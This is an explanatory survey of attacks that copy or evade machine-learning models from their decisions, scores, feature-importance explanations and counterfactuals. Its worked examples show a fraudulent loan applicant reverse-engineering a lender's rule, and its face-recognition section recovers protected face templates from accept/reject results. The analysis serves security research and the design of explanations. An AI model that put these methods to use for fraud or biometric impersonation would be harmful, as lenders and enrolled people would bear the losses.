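Lowd and Meek published an attack of this kind on linear models in 2005. It searches along lines for points very close to the boundary, then calculates the weights from them. The number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the precision, so halving the error takes about one more query per search.

Tramèr and colleagues ran this attack on the two-outcome logistic regressions they had already copied using exact scores. It took about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most. The average is 50 times the 41 queries needed with scores, but would still have cost only about a dollar at Google's price at the time. The increase is proportionally much smaller for the example lender, from four replies to 30, probably because finding an income to the nearest $100 requires less precision.

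They also tried adaptive retraining, which produced a good copy with fewer queries. The attacker sends some random queries, trains a surrogate on the replies, and then queries the points where the surrogate is least certain, which lie along its decision boundary. After several rounds and an average of 827 queries, the surrogates agreed with the original models on more than 99% of inputs. Given enough queries, the Lowd and Meek attack was more accurate.

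Adaptive retraining also suits application forms better, because an applicant can't submit an occupation halfway between "nurse" and "driver". Lowd and Meek noted that their attack fails when the attacker can only fill in the form and can't directly set the yes-or-no columns that the model makes from it. Tramèr and colleagues found that this restriction made no major difference to adaptive retraining on their linear models.

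More complicated models took far more queries to copy. For logistic regressions with more than two outcomes, reaching an agreement rate above 99.9% took 26,000 queries on average, about 100 times as many as with scores. A lender that sorts applicants into several interest-rate bands would use this type of model. For neural networks, an average of 108,200 queries produced copies that agreed on about 99% of test cases, and choosing the queries cleverly was little better than choosing them at random. A lender would probably notice 108,200 applications from one group of fraudsters. Hiding the score therefore protects a neural network against copying much better than it protects a simple scorecard.

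### Getting one application through

An attacker can evade a model using only its yes-or-no decisions, without copying the whole model. The Boundary Attack, published in 2017, starts from an input that already gets the wrong decision and takes random steps along the boundary, gradually moving closer to the original input. HopSkipJump, from 2020, chooses its steps more carefully by trying many small random changes at a point on the boundary and comparing those that flip the decision with those that don't. This shows roughly which direction leads most directly across the boundary, which is the information a score would have given.

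These attacks were designed for images, where they need many tries. Dong and colleagues prove that with purely random steps, the number of tries needed for one improvement grows with the square of the number of values in the image. Their own method biases the steps towards the original image and searches a smaller version of it. A loan form has far fewer entries than an image has values, so attacking one takes far fewer tries.

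Kazoom and colleagues adapted the approach to tables of data. Their attack makes larger and larger changes to an application until the decision flips, then uses bisection to find the boundary. It then moves the entries back towards their original values one at a time, as long as the new decision holds. In a loan application, this last step would remove unnecessary lies.

On a public dataset of credit-card applications, the attack succeeded at least 95.7% of the time against every model tested, including logistic regression and several kinds of tree model. Earlier attacks without access to the model's internals succeeded between 32% and 86% of the time on the same data, depending on the model.

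The attack ran for at most ten rounds, and it used all ten against nearly all the models on the credit data. Ten rounds could require more than ten applications, since a round can include several queries and the final clean-up may need several for each entry. The attacker would also need a source of SHAP values. The success rates are good evidence that small changes can flip a credit model's decision, but much weaker evidence of how many refusals a real applicant would receive before succeeding.

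### Recovering a face from successes and failures

Face-recognition systems convert each photograph into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, and store an enrolled person's vector as their template. Two photographs of the same person give similar vectors, so the system accepts a new photograph if its vector is close enough to the template. Some systems keep the template encrypted even during the comparison and reveal only whether the attempt succeeded.

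Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2025) showed in *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* that those successes and failures are enough to recover the template. The vectors that the system accepts form a sphere centred on the template, so the attacker has to locate that centre by testing which points the system accepts.

The attacker first submits other people's faces until the system wrongly accepts one. From that point, the attacker moves the full width of the sphere in a random direction, which is certain to land outside it. The attacker then bisects between the two points to find a point on the surface, and repeats this in other random directions.

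All the surface points are the same distance from the centre, and this is enough to calculate where it is. In two dimensions the sphere is a circle, and three points are enough. Suppose they are (5, 2), (2, 5) and (−1, 2), and call the centre (a, b). Its distances from (5, 2) and (−1, 2) are equal:

(a − 5)² + (b − 2)² = (a + 1)² + (b − 2)²

The squares cancel, leaving 12a = 24, so a = 2. Comparing (5, 2) with (2, 5) in the same way gives b = 2. The attacker never needs to know the radius for this step. With d numbers in the template, the calculation takes d + 1 surface points, and the expected number of attempts is:

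1/FMR + P(d + 1)

FMR is the false match rate, the share of other people's faces that the system wrongly accepts. P is the number of halvings in each search. The experiments set P to 20 and used two common face models, ArcFace and FaceNet, which both turn a face into 512 numbers. With a false match rate of 1%, the attack takes 100 + 20 × 513 = 10,360 attempts on average, rising to 11,260 at a rate of 0.1%.

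If the system shows its similarity scores, 512 or 513 attempts are enough, depending on how it measures similarity. So it takes twenty yes-or-no replies to replace each score. That is about the expected number, because halving a range twenty times locates a point to one part in a million, roughly the precision of a six-digit number.

The researchers enrolled 300 people from a public collection of face photographs and recovered their templates almost exactly, with an error below 0.00007 on a scale where the system accepted differences of about 1 or more. They then used an image generator to turn each recovered template into a realistic face. Between 99% and 100% of these faces passed when tested on the same face model against the photograph used at enrolment (the paper's summary says more than 98%). Between 34% and 80% passed on a different face model against a different photograph of the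 same person, so a stolen template is most useful for getting into the system it came from.

The paper calls this the first attack to recover templates so accurately from yes-or-no replies. Simoens, Bringer and colleagues (2011), in *Analysis of Biometric Authentication Protocols in the Blackbox Model*, described an earlier attack, a "center search", on simpler templates made of n bits. Starting from an accepted sample, it flips bits until the system rejects the sample, then tests the bits individually to find which were wrong. If the system tolerates t wrong bits, this takes at most 2t + n queries. The newer attack extends the idea to the long lists of decimal numbers that current face models produce.

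In a follow-up, *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?*, Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026) cut the total from over 10,000 attempts to about 2,000. They added an image generator trained on faces, which reduced the number of surface points needed. Their best attack using scores needs about 50 attempts, so hiding the score still multiplies the number of attempts by around 40.

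### Who can submit a feature vector

Both versions of the attack assume that the attacker can send the system any list of 512 numbers. An ordinary applicant can only show a face to a camera, and the company's software computes the numbers. Bisection requires a vector exactly halfway between two others, so an attacker limited to the camera would have to find or make a picture that produced it.

Rahimi and colleagues defend the assumption as common in this field and describe an attacker who controls the sensor or can use the face model inside it. That could be an insider, or someone who has tampered with an app that computes the vector on the phone and sends it to the company. The attack would be much harder if the company computed the vector on its own server, from video it had checked for signs of a live person.

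The attacker also needs access to the company's face model, to convert other people's photographs into vectors for the opening search. ArcFace and FaceNet are publicly available, but a commercial supplier may keep its model private. The attacker must make every attempt as the same enrolled person, and even 2,000 attempts would be far more than a system that caps failed logins allows.

Attackers who can submit only pictures have other methods, but these need something extra. Dong and colleagues' method works from decisions alone if the attacker starts with a photograph of the victim. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, needed no such photograph, but they did need scores. They submitted 100 face images per target to Amazon's Rekognition service and used the similarity scores to work out what the target looked like. The faces they generated passed 92.8% of the time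 at a threshold of 99 out of 100, the setting Amazon recommends for law enforcement.

None of these studies recovers an unknown face using only ordinary pictures and yes-or-no decisions. Hiding the score therefore seems to protect a face check better than it protects a lender, whose applicants enter many of the model's inputs themselves.

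## Reason lists and feature-importance explanations

A lender that hides its scores may still have to explain its refusals. In the United States, a lender that turns down a credit application must give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Even a short list of reasons suggests which entry on the application to change. Some software goes further and shows a number for how much each entry affected the score, and a full set of these numbers can reveal the hidden score.

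The example lender could explain its refusal of the usual applicant ($40,000, 0.8 of the credit limit used, two years in the job) in any of these ways:

| Explanation | Reply | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Reason list | 1. Too much of the credit limit in use. 2. Income too low | The order of the entries that hurt most |
| SHAP values | Income −0.5, credit use −1.5, years in job 0 | The size and direction of each entry's effect, in points of z |
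| Gradient | Income +0.053 per $10,000, credit use −0.315 for the whole limit, years in job +0.021 per year | How fast the score changes with each entry |

SHAP values always compare the applicant with a baseline. Here the baseline is the average person who only just gets approved, who in this invented population earns $50,000, uses 30% of the limit and has two years in the job. If the baseline were someone whose entries are all zero, the SHAP values would be the terms of the lender's formula (+2.0, −2.4 and +0.4).

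### What the order of the reasons reveals

Lenders have some freedom in how they choose reasons. The official commentary on the US rules gives two example methods, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). A lender can list the entries on which the applicant fell furthest below people at or slightly above the passing score, or furthest below applicants in general.

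The choice of comparison group can change which reason the letter lists first. Compared with people who only just passed, the example applicant loses 1.5 points on credit use and 0.5 on income, so credit use comes first. Suppose that applicants in general average $70,000 in income, credit use of 0.6 of the limit and four years in the job. Compared with them, the same applicant loses 1.5 points on income and only 0.6 on credit use, so income comes first. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which revolving credit (mostly card debt) became the largest contribution once the comparison group had more similar histories of missed payments, although the applicant's record and the model had not changed. An attacker therefore can't assume that the first reason is the entry with the largest weight.

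A reason helps an attacker evade the model only if they can falsify the entry it refers to. Someone who controls only the application form can't change credit use and has to look further down the list to "income too low", which identifies the entry to change but not the figure to put there. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) lists "length of employment" among the sample reasons in the US rules, and applicants often type that in themselves too. "Unable to verify income", another sample reason, suggests to a fraudster that the forged payslip was the problem and that the claimed income might have been high enough.

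A patient attacker could learn more from the order of the reasons. With 0.8 of the credit limit in use, credit use lowers the applicant's score by 1.5 points. A stated income of $20,000 would also lower it by 1.5 points, so income moves to the top of the list when the applicant states less than $20,000. The attacker can find this threshold by bisection. On a second credit file with 0.7 of the limit in use, the threshold is $26,000. A tenth of the credit limit therefore affects the score as much as $6,000 of income, which matches the true ratio of the two weights.

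That search uses only refused applications, whereas bisection on decisions also requires an approved one. But it would take about 20 refusals and two credit files, and it works only if the lender keeps the same comparison group throughout. No one seems to have published a test of anything like it on real refusal letters.

### From SHAP values to the hidden score

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) proposes calculating refusal reasons with Shapley values, the game-theory concept behind SHAP. A lender that uses this method already has a number for each entry in the reason list, but leaves these numbers, which would be very useful to an attacker, out of the refusal letter.

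To calculate them, SHAP starts from the comparison person and swaps in the applicant's entries one at a time, noting how much each swap changes the result. It averages over all the possible orders of swapping. In a model that just adds up points, the order makes no difference, and each SHAP value is:

weight × (applicant's entry − comparison person's entry)

The attacker knows the applicant's entries but not the weights or the comparison person, so one reply isn't enough. A second application, with an income of $50,000, credit use at 0.7 of the limit and three years in the job, produces SHAP values of 0, −1.2 and +0.2. The value for income has risen by 0.5 for an extra $10,000, the value for credit use by 0.3 for using 0.1 less of the limit, and the value for time in the job by 0.2 for one more year, so the weights are 0.5, −3 and 0.2. The attacker changed all three entries at once, and scores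 alone wouldn't have shown how much each change contributed, because a score combines their effects.

SHAP values also add up to the difference between the applicant's result and the comparison person's. The values in the first reply add up to −2, which is the applicant's distance from the threshold because the comparison person is at the threshold. A lender that shows applicants these values is in effect showing them the score. If the lender compares applicants with the general average, the attacker also needs that average person's result, which SHAP software calls the base value and often displays on its charts.

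Suppose a dishonest borrower reapplies, changing only the stated income, to $50,000. The reply shows a remaining shortfall of 1.5 points, and by comparing it with the first reply, the borrower learns that each extra $10,000 adds half a point. The third application, at $80,000, succeeds, as it did with exact scores. On models that combine entries in more complicated ways, an entry's SHAP value can also depend on the other entries, so two replies give only a rough estimate of its effect.

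### What one gradient is worth

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, point out that the gradient of a linear model simply is its list of weights, so a single reply gives them all away. For a logistic regression with score p, the only extra factor is p(1 − p):

gradient = p(1 − p) × weights

The example applicant's score is 0.119, so p(1 − p) is 0.105. Dividing the three rates in the first table by 0.105 gives the weights 0.5, −3 and 0.2. The attacker can then calculate the constant from the log-odds of the score, so one reply containing a score and a gradient is enough to copy the whole model. If the lender hides the score, the attacker can still calculate the ratios of the weights, because all three rates contain the same unknown factor.

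In the handwritten-digit experiment described earlier, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries. That figure measures how accurately the copy read digits, not how often it agreed with the original. The experiment used a convolutional network, a common type of model for images, and Milli and colleagues trained the copy to match the original's gradients as well as its answers. Their simplest model, which had one layer, took one gradient query to copy instead of 784 ordinary ones. For two larger networks that sort colour photographs, gradients cut the number of queries only about tenfold.

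They also proved that an attacker can use gradients to recover the weights of a network with one hidden layer of h units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs it if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network's gradient stays constant until a unit switches on or off, and an attacker can find these switching points by bisection along a random line through input space. The jump in the gradient at each point equals that unit's weights, apart from the sign, and 2h more queries settle the signs. The total number of gradient queries grows roughly in proportion to h log h, however many inputs the model takes.

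Without gradient explanations, an attacker can estimate each gradient from ordinary scores, but this multiplies the total number of queries by roughly the number of inputs. A small picture of a digit has 784 inputs, while a credit model like the smaller Equifax network has only about 30, so the explanations probably save an attacker fewer queries against a lender than they did in the tests on images. The proof also requires the hidden units' weights to be linearly independent, which rules out networks with more hidden units than inputs.

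### Using explanations to choose the next query

An applicant is much more likely to see LIME or SHAP numbers than a raw gradient. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an application, runs them through the model and fits a simple linear formula to the results. *AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023) notes that Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft offer one or both methods with their model-hosting services. The attack in the paper uses the explanations to choose which application to submit next.

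The attacker starts with a few real examples of each outcome, submits one, and uses the explanation to pick out the entries that mattered most. A LIME explanation gives a range for each of these, such as "income between $35,000 and $55,000", so the attacker sends a new application with the income just outside that range. A SHAP explanation has no ranges, so the attacker has to choose how far to move each entry. After repeating this until the query budget runs out, the attacker trains a surrogate on the decisions, without using scores at any stage.

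| Dataset | Type of model | Explanation | Queries | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (flowers) | Decision tree | LIME | 10 | 100% |
| Breast Cancer | Logistic regression | SHAP | 100 | 99.2% |
| Adult (census records) | Logistic regression | SHAP | 1,000 | 99.8% |
| Adult (census records) | Decision tree | SHAP | 1,000 | 93.7% |

Oksuz and colleagues compare these budgets with attacks that recover a model exactly, which took 1,485 queries for the census logistic regression and 18,323 for the census tree. For logistic regression, a fairer comparison is Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive retraining, which used neither scores nor explanations and needed 827 queries on average. The comparison is rough because the models differed, but it gives little reason to think that explanations saved AUTOLYCUS many queries on logistic regression.

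The attack did badly when many features mattered. On a dataset of nursery-school applications, fidelity averaged about 91% with LIME and 81% with SHAP. On a mushroom dataset, the SHAP version barely improved on a copy trained only on the starting examples, except against logistic regression. The LIME version missed parts of the census decision tree, which had more than 20 levels. The attack was useless against image classifiers because a single pixel carries so little information.

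The SHAP version is also the closest to a test of reason lists. It ignores the size and sign of the SHAP values and uses only the order of the top three entries, which is roughly what a refusal letter with three reasons contains. In a separate LIME test on the census logistic regression, an attacker who changed only the top entry in each reply never got above 77% fidelity. With the top five, fidelity reached 95% after 1,000 queries, and adding more made little difference. This suggests a letter with one reason would be much less useful for copying a model than a letter with five. The parallel isn't exact, because the attacker in these tests got an explanation for every query, while lenders send reasons only with refusals.

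### Evasion with and without explanations

Most of this research is about copying models, but Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, studied evasion attacks, which alter features of an input to make a model misclassify it. They ran the attacks with and without explanations on eight models that detect malicious software or read handwritten digits. In the basic attack, an average of about 36% of the changes pushed the model towards the correct answer.

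The guided version first used LIME or SHAP to find the features that supported the correct answer, and changed only those. It lowered every model's accuracy further, by an average of 13.4 percentage points. A loan applicant would probably gain less from an explanation, because almost anyone can guess that a higher income helps, while few people know whether loading a particular system file makes a program look malicious. An explanation would be most useful for entries where the applicant can't easily guess which answer helps, such as occupation.

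*Feature Importance Guided Attack* (2021) needs less information. It uses a ranking of the features by importance and the average value of each feature in the model's data, and moves the top features toward the other class. It succeeded 94% of the time on average across four phishing datasets and a financial one. When the researchers allowed only changes that produced a valid phishing site looking identical to the original, the average dropped to 13%. Loan fraud has similar limits, because a false income has to fit the payslip and the occupation. So a ranking may be enough to find a change that would alter the model's decision, but most such changes may be impossible to carry out.

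### Measuring what the explanation adds

In their 2026 review, Oksuz and colleagues argue that researchers should judge an explanation by comparing the same attacker with and without it. They call the difference marginal leakage:

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

M is a measure of the attack A's success, such as fidelity. The attacker has the model's ordinary output o, background knowledge K and a query budget Q in both cases, but has the explanation e only in the first. Researchers can also fix the fidelity and count the queries that the explanation saves.

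The second version is easy to apply to the example lender. If applicants see exact scores, an attacker needs four replies to copy the model without SHAP values and two with them. If applicants see only the decision, the attacker needs about 30 replies without SHAP values but still only two with them, provided the attacker knows that the comparison person is at the threshold. SHAP values therefore save the attacker two replies when scores are shown and about 28 when they are hidden, so a lender that hides its scores loses the most by giving detailed explanations.

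Few studies cleanly compare the same attack with and without explanations. AUTOLYCUS compares its attack with others, but none of them is the same search without the explanations. The 2026 review cites one study that does make the comparison, using image models. Adding explanations raised the copy's accuracy by 1.25 percentage points on handwritten digits and 9.25 points on a set of colour photographs. Query counts are also hard to compare, because a query that returns an explanation can draw on many runs of the model. To produce a single LIME report, the lender may run its model hundreds of times on altered applications, which an attacker would otherwise have to send one by one.

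The review also sorts attacks by how the attacker gets hold of the explanation. The five paths, with examples of what each might mean at a lender, are:

| Path | Example |
|---|---|
| Target-released | The lender sends an explanation with its reply to the attacker's application |
| Attacker-derived | The attacker works out an explanation from scores or decisions |
| Secondary disclosure | The attacker finds or steals a report about another customer |
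| Privileged access | An employee uses the lender's internal analysis tools |
| Released global artifact | The lender publishes a simplified version of its whole model |

A lender that stops showing explanations only prevents attackers from using the ones it releases. If it still shows scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient from them, as with the example lender's four replies. The attacker can also run LIME by submitting the altered applications as queries, or train a surrogate and calculate SHAP values on it without further queries. The review covers one attack on image models in which explanations derived by the attacker gave part of the advantage that the service's own explanations gave.

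Hiding explanations forces an attacker to send more queries. For a model with 30 entries, estimating one gradient takes 31 scores instead of a single reply. Hiding the scores as well increases the number of queries further.

### What explanations reveal about people

Detailed explanations can also expose personal data. The attack described earlier works out a stranger's entries from that person's SHAP report. Oksuz and colleagues report that its developers demonstrated it on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. It was generally most successful against neural networks, and it recovered the entries that mattered most to the model more reliably than the others. A later study showed that the reconstruction can be perfect for linear regression with exact SHAP values.

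Leaving a sensitive entry out of the model doesn't always protect it. Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, trained a second model to guess people's race and sex from explanations. Even when the original model had used neither, the second model inferred them from the explanations of other entries, with an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.83 for race and 0.77 for sex. To train such a model, an attacker needs similar records that include race and sex.

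Explanations can also help an attacker find out whether a person's record was in the training data. In *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy*, Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues (2026) did this with all seven explanation methods they tested, including SHAP, though they had picked methods whose output contains values from the training data. The attack was weaker in a setting closer to lending. In *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems*, Gul and Homayounvala (2026) used SHAP values from a fraud-detection model and guessed correctly 61.67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They had deliberately tuned the model to overfit, which makes such attacks easier, and trained the attacker on examples labelled by whether they were in the training data. An outsider attacking a well-built credit model would probably do worse.

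## Explanations that say what would have been approved

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar application that the lender would have approved. It shows a refused applicant how far the entries would have to change, while a reason list shows only which entries hurt the application. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argued for this format in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, using the example of someone who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got one on £45,000.

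Wachter and colleagues wanted applicants to be able to understand a decision, challenge it, and work out what to change before trying again. Someone who really earns £46,000 can see from the explanation that the lender has the wrong figure. If the smallest change that would have led to approval includes a different race, the applicant has evidence of discrimination. They also offered this kind of explanation as a compromise with firms that worry about trade secrets and about applicants gaming their models, because it doesn't disclose how the model works. But if the model is as simple as the example lender's, a few of these explanations are enough to work out the whole decision rule.

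### How software finds a nearby approval

To find a counterfactual, the software searches for a made-up application that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ × (its score − target score)² + its distance from the real application

The search starts with a low value of λ, which keeps the made-up application close to the real one. It then raises λ until the score is near enough to the target, which is 0.5 for the example lender.

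Measuring the distance takes some care, because dollars and years aren't comparable. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the entry's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies between people, and adding up the results. Suppose these deviations are $20,000 for income, 0.2 for credit use and three years for time in the job. The usual applicant ($40,000, 0.8 of the limit used, two years in the job) could then reach the threshold in these ways:

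| Change | Distance |
|---|---|
| Income from $40,000 to $80,000 | 2.0 |
| Credit use from 0.8 to 0.13 | 3.3 |
| Years in job from 2 to 12 | 3.3 |

Changing income alone requires the smallest total change, so the lender replies "approved at an income of $80,000". Mixing in some of the other changes would only increase the total. Adding up the changes in this way tends to produce advice about one or two entries, which people find easier to follow.

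Straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) spreads the suggested change across several features. With the same units, the nearest approved application has an income of about $63,300, credit use of 0.66 and 4.1 years in the job.

The search can also produce nonsense. When Wachter and colleagues tried it on a model of law students' grades, one result changed a student's race to 0.3, although the data allowed only 0 and 1. They had to restrict race to those two values.

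They also note that researchers were already using much the same search to find the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it. A lender that sends counterfactuals is therefore running an evasion search for every refused applicant, including dishonest ones.

### A boundary point in one reply

The explanation "Approved at an income of $80,000" gives an attacker a point on the example lender's decision boundary. Finding the same point by bisection took about ten yes-or-no replies and required an approved application to start from. With the explanation, a dishonest borrower needs only two applications, the refused one and a second that claims an income of $80,000 and is approved. The same fraud took three applications when the lender showed exact scores and six when it showed only decisions.

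Three such replies fix the whole boundary. Suppose the lender always answers in terms of income, and the attacker submits three applications that it refuses:

| Credit use | Years in job | Income that would have been enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | $80,000 |
| 0.7 | 2 | $74,000 |
| 0.8 | 3 | $76,000 |

A tenth of the credit limit is therefore worth $6,000 of income, and a year in the job is worth $4,000. The attacker can write down the lender's rule:

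income needed = $40,000 + $60,000 × (share of credit limit used) − $4,000 × (years in job)

The rule found from these three replies gives the same decision as the lender on every application. It doesn't give the probabilities, but neither did the rule that took about 30 yes-or-no replies. The three replies require two credit files. An attacker with only one file can find the rule for that file from two replies.

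Otto and colleagues prove that an attack like this works on any linear model. When the distance measure adds up the changes, their general method needs one more counterfactual than the model has entries, which makes four for the example lender. It needs the extra one because it uses the first reply to find out which way the answers point.

With straight-line distance, a single counterfactual is enough to show which way a flat boundary faces, because the shortest route to the boundary meets it at a right angle. In the mixed advice above, income rose by 2.33 (in $10,000s), credit use fell by 0.14 and time in the job rose by 2.09 years. Dividing each change by the square of its unit (2, 0.2 and 3) gives about 0.58, −3.5 and 0.23, which are in the same proportions as the lender's weights of 0.5, −3 and 0.2. The attacker has to know the units, but might be able to estimate them fairly well from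 public data on similar borrowers. For a linear model, then, advice that spreads small changes over several entries reveals more than advice to change one.

A lender may prefer to add a margin to its advice, so that an applicant who falls slightly short of it still gets approved. Otto and colleagues call this a robust counterfactual and find that it doubles the number of queries needed to copy the model. The extra queries are for the decision on each starting application, which a refused applicant already has, so the doubling helps a lender less than it might seem to. Their proof also assumes that the attacker knows the size of the margin. Keeping the margin secret would make the attacker's copy of the model less accurate, but it wouldn't stop a dishonest borrower from using the suggested figure to get approved.

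### Copying a neural network

A neural network's boundary can curve, so a few points don't determine it. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) trained a surrogate instead, in what they describe as the first study of extraction using counterfactuals. They sent made-up or real records to a network and trained the surrogate on each record with its decision, and on the one counterfactual returned for it. Every query therefore produced an example on each side of the boundary, which is useful to an attacker whose applications would nearly all be refused.

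On the Adult census data, the surrogate's fidelity depended on how much the attacker knew about the people the model was trained on.

| What the attacker knows | Fidelity after 100 queries | Fidelity after 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Has real records of similar people | 89% | 94–95% |
| Knows how common each value of each entry is | 86% | about 93% |
| Knows only the range of each entry | 82% | 84–86% |

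The middle row is probably closest to a fraudster's position, since official statistics show how incomes and ages are distributed. Knowing the network's design made little difference. The attacker can also prepare all the queries in advance and send them at once.

The attack did even better on a dataset of Taiwanese credit-card customers, where the surrogate reached 97% fidelity after 100 queries. A surrogate trained on 4,948 decisions without counterfactuals reached 88.5%. That comparison probably exaggerates how much the counterfactuals helped. The weaker surrogate was right about 77.9% of customers, which is almost exactly the share who didn't default, so it may have learned to do little more than predict "no default" for everyone. The same seems to have happened on Adult, where the surrogate without counterfactuals was right 76% of the time and about 76% of people earn $50,000 or less.

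### Asking what would turn an approval into a refusal

Wang, Qian and Miao (2022), in *DualCF*, noticed that the attacker's own applications may be far from the real model's boundary, while the counterfactuals are close to it. A surrogate trained on both tends to put its boundary halfway between them, which is too far from the counterfactuals.

Suppose the example lender aims for a score of 0.6 in its advice, to leave a margin. It tells the applicant on $40,000 that $88,109 would be enough. A surrogate trained on those two incomes would probably put the cut-off near $64,000, which is $16,000 too low.

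In DualCF, the attacker submits the counterfactual as a new application and asks for its counterfactual. Here the attacker applies with $88,109 and asks what would have led to a refusal. If the lender uses the same margin in the other direction, aiming for a score of 0.4, it answers $71,891. The midpoint of the two answers is $80,000, the true cut-off. Wang and colleagues prove that for a linear model and straight-line distance, one such pair reveals the entire boundary, even if the attacker doesn't know the margin.

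For neural networks, DualCF trains a surrogate on many of these pairs. The tests included two credit datasets: Give Me Some Credit, which covers financial distress, and HELOC, which covers home-equity credit lines. DualCF produced the most faithful copies when queries were few, but the other attacks caught up as queries increased. Its results also varied less from run to run. The charts appear to count starting applications, and DualCF makes two requests for each one, so it may save fewer requests than the charts suggest.

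The larger obstacle is that the attack requires a lender that explains approvals, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is uncommon. An approved borrower might want to know what would put a future renewal at risk, but a lender has much less reason to explain an approval than a refusal.

### Recovering trees and forests exactly

Surrogates are approximate, and the attacker can't be sure where they are wrong. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, devised an attack that recovers the decisions of a tree model exactly. Their Tree Reconstruction Attack exploits the fact that a tree cuts the space of possible applications into boxes, with one decision in each. It works as follows:

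1. Start with one box containing every possible application.
2. Submit the application at the centre of the box, and ask for the nearest application inside the box that would get a different decision.
3. If there is one, cut the box in two at the value where the decision changes, and repeat from step 2 for each part. If several entries changed, cut at each of them.
4. If there isn't one, every application in the box gets the same decision. Record it and go on to the next box.

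Khouna and colleagues illustrate this with a model that takes two entries, each from 0 to 1, so the possible applications form a square. The attacker starts at (0.5, 0.5), and the nearest application with a different decision is (0.5, 0.4). Only the second entry has changed, so the attacker splits the square where that entry equals 0.4. The next query, from the centre of the upper part, reveals a split in that part where the first entry equals 0.7, which leaves three rectangles to check. Each further reply either reveals another split or confirms that a rectangle has a single decision throughout.

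Yes-or-no replies can't provide that confirmation. If an attacker tries a thousand applications in a region and all are refused, the attacker still can't rule out a small pocket of approvals that those applications missed.

The number of replies depends on how the cuts are arranged. For a tree with n cut-offs, even an attacker who already knew the answer would need at least 2n + 1 replies to confirm it. The most that the Tree Reconstruction Attack can need is:

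2 × (s₁ + 1)(s₂ + 1) … (s_m + 1) − 1

Here s₁ is the number of cut-offs on the first entry, s₂ the number on the second, and so on for all m entries. With two entries and one cut-off on each, the worst case is 7 replies and the minimum is 5. With five entries and two cut-offs on each, the worst case is 485 and the minimum is 21. The worst case arises when the attacker finds the least important cut-offs first and then has to rediscover the others in every piece. Khouna and colleagues prove that no attack that divides up the space in this way can guarantee a lower ratio of replies to the minimum.

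In Khouna and colleagues' experiments, the attack usually did far better than its main rival, PathFinding, which Tramèr and colleagues used to recover the German Credit tree in 1,722 queries. Khouna and colleagues set PathFinding's precision to 0.00001. At that precision, PathFinding has to halve the range about 17 times to locate a cut-off on an entry that runs from 0 to 1, while a counterfactual reveals it in one reply.

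The new attack usually needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than the other attack to recover the whole tree. The tests used trees of various sizes trained on several public datasets, including German Credit and the Taiwanese credit-card data. The gap was smaller for large trees trained on census and student-performance data, which had more than 40 features after processing, compared with 14 and 19 for the two credit datasets.

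Unlike PathFinding, the attack also works on random forests, in which many trees vote on each decision. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending in Florida, Khouna and colleagues exactly recovered forests of 5 to 100 trees, using an average of 74 to 148 queries depending on the forest's size. Bigger forests didn't take many more queries because much of the content of the extra trees is redundant, and one smaller tree can reproduce the same decisions.

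Those counts are probably too low for a typical lender. The COMPAS models used only five entries, three of them yes-or-no questions, so there were few possible cuts to find. Khouna and colleagues did not test forests on any other dataset, and a forest with 14 or 19 entries could take many more queries.

### What the exact attack needs from the lender

The Tree Reconstruction Attack needs more than a refusal letter with a counterfactual. The lender would have to give a counterfactual for any made-up application, including ones it approves. It would have to find the nearest counterfactual exactly, which Khouna and colleagues did with an optimisation solver called OCEAN. It would also have to search only inside the box the attacker chose, and report when the box contained no counterfactual. Without the box, different starting points could keep leading to the same nearby cut-off, and the attacker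 couldn't confirm that a region contained no counterfactual.

Few tools for applicants offer anything like this. The closest would be a web page that lets people lock some entries and set a range for the others, such as an income between $40,000 and $50,000, to see what would happen. This would help someone plan a loan application, but it would also bring the exact attack much closer to working.

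Attacks that train a surrogate don't need the nearest counterfactuals. Khouna and colleagues ran two such attacks, DualCF and the one from Aïvodji and colleagues, with counterfactuals from OCEAN and from DiCE, a program that looks for varied counterfactuals and doesn't guarantee that any of them is the nearest. Both attacks generally made better copies with DiCE's counterfactuals, probably because these were more spread out and didn't all lie right next to the boundary. The difference sometimes vanished or reversed after many queries.

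A lender therefore can't assume that approximate advice is safe. Such advice leaves an attacker without a guaranteed way to copy a tree model exactly, but it can make an approximate copy easier to train.

### Several routes to approval

The nearest counterfactual may be useless to the person who receives it. An applicant can't easily double their income, but may be able to pay down a credit card. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend offering several different counterfactuals, so that people can choose one that suits them.

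For the example lender, a helpful refusal letter might list all three changes that would each have been enough for approval: an income of $80,000, credit use of 13%, or twelve years in the job. Each change gives a separate point on the boundary, so an attacker can calculate the lender's decision rule from this one letter. A dishonest borrower can skip the calculation and lie about whichever of the three is easiest to forge.

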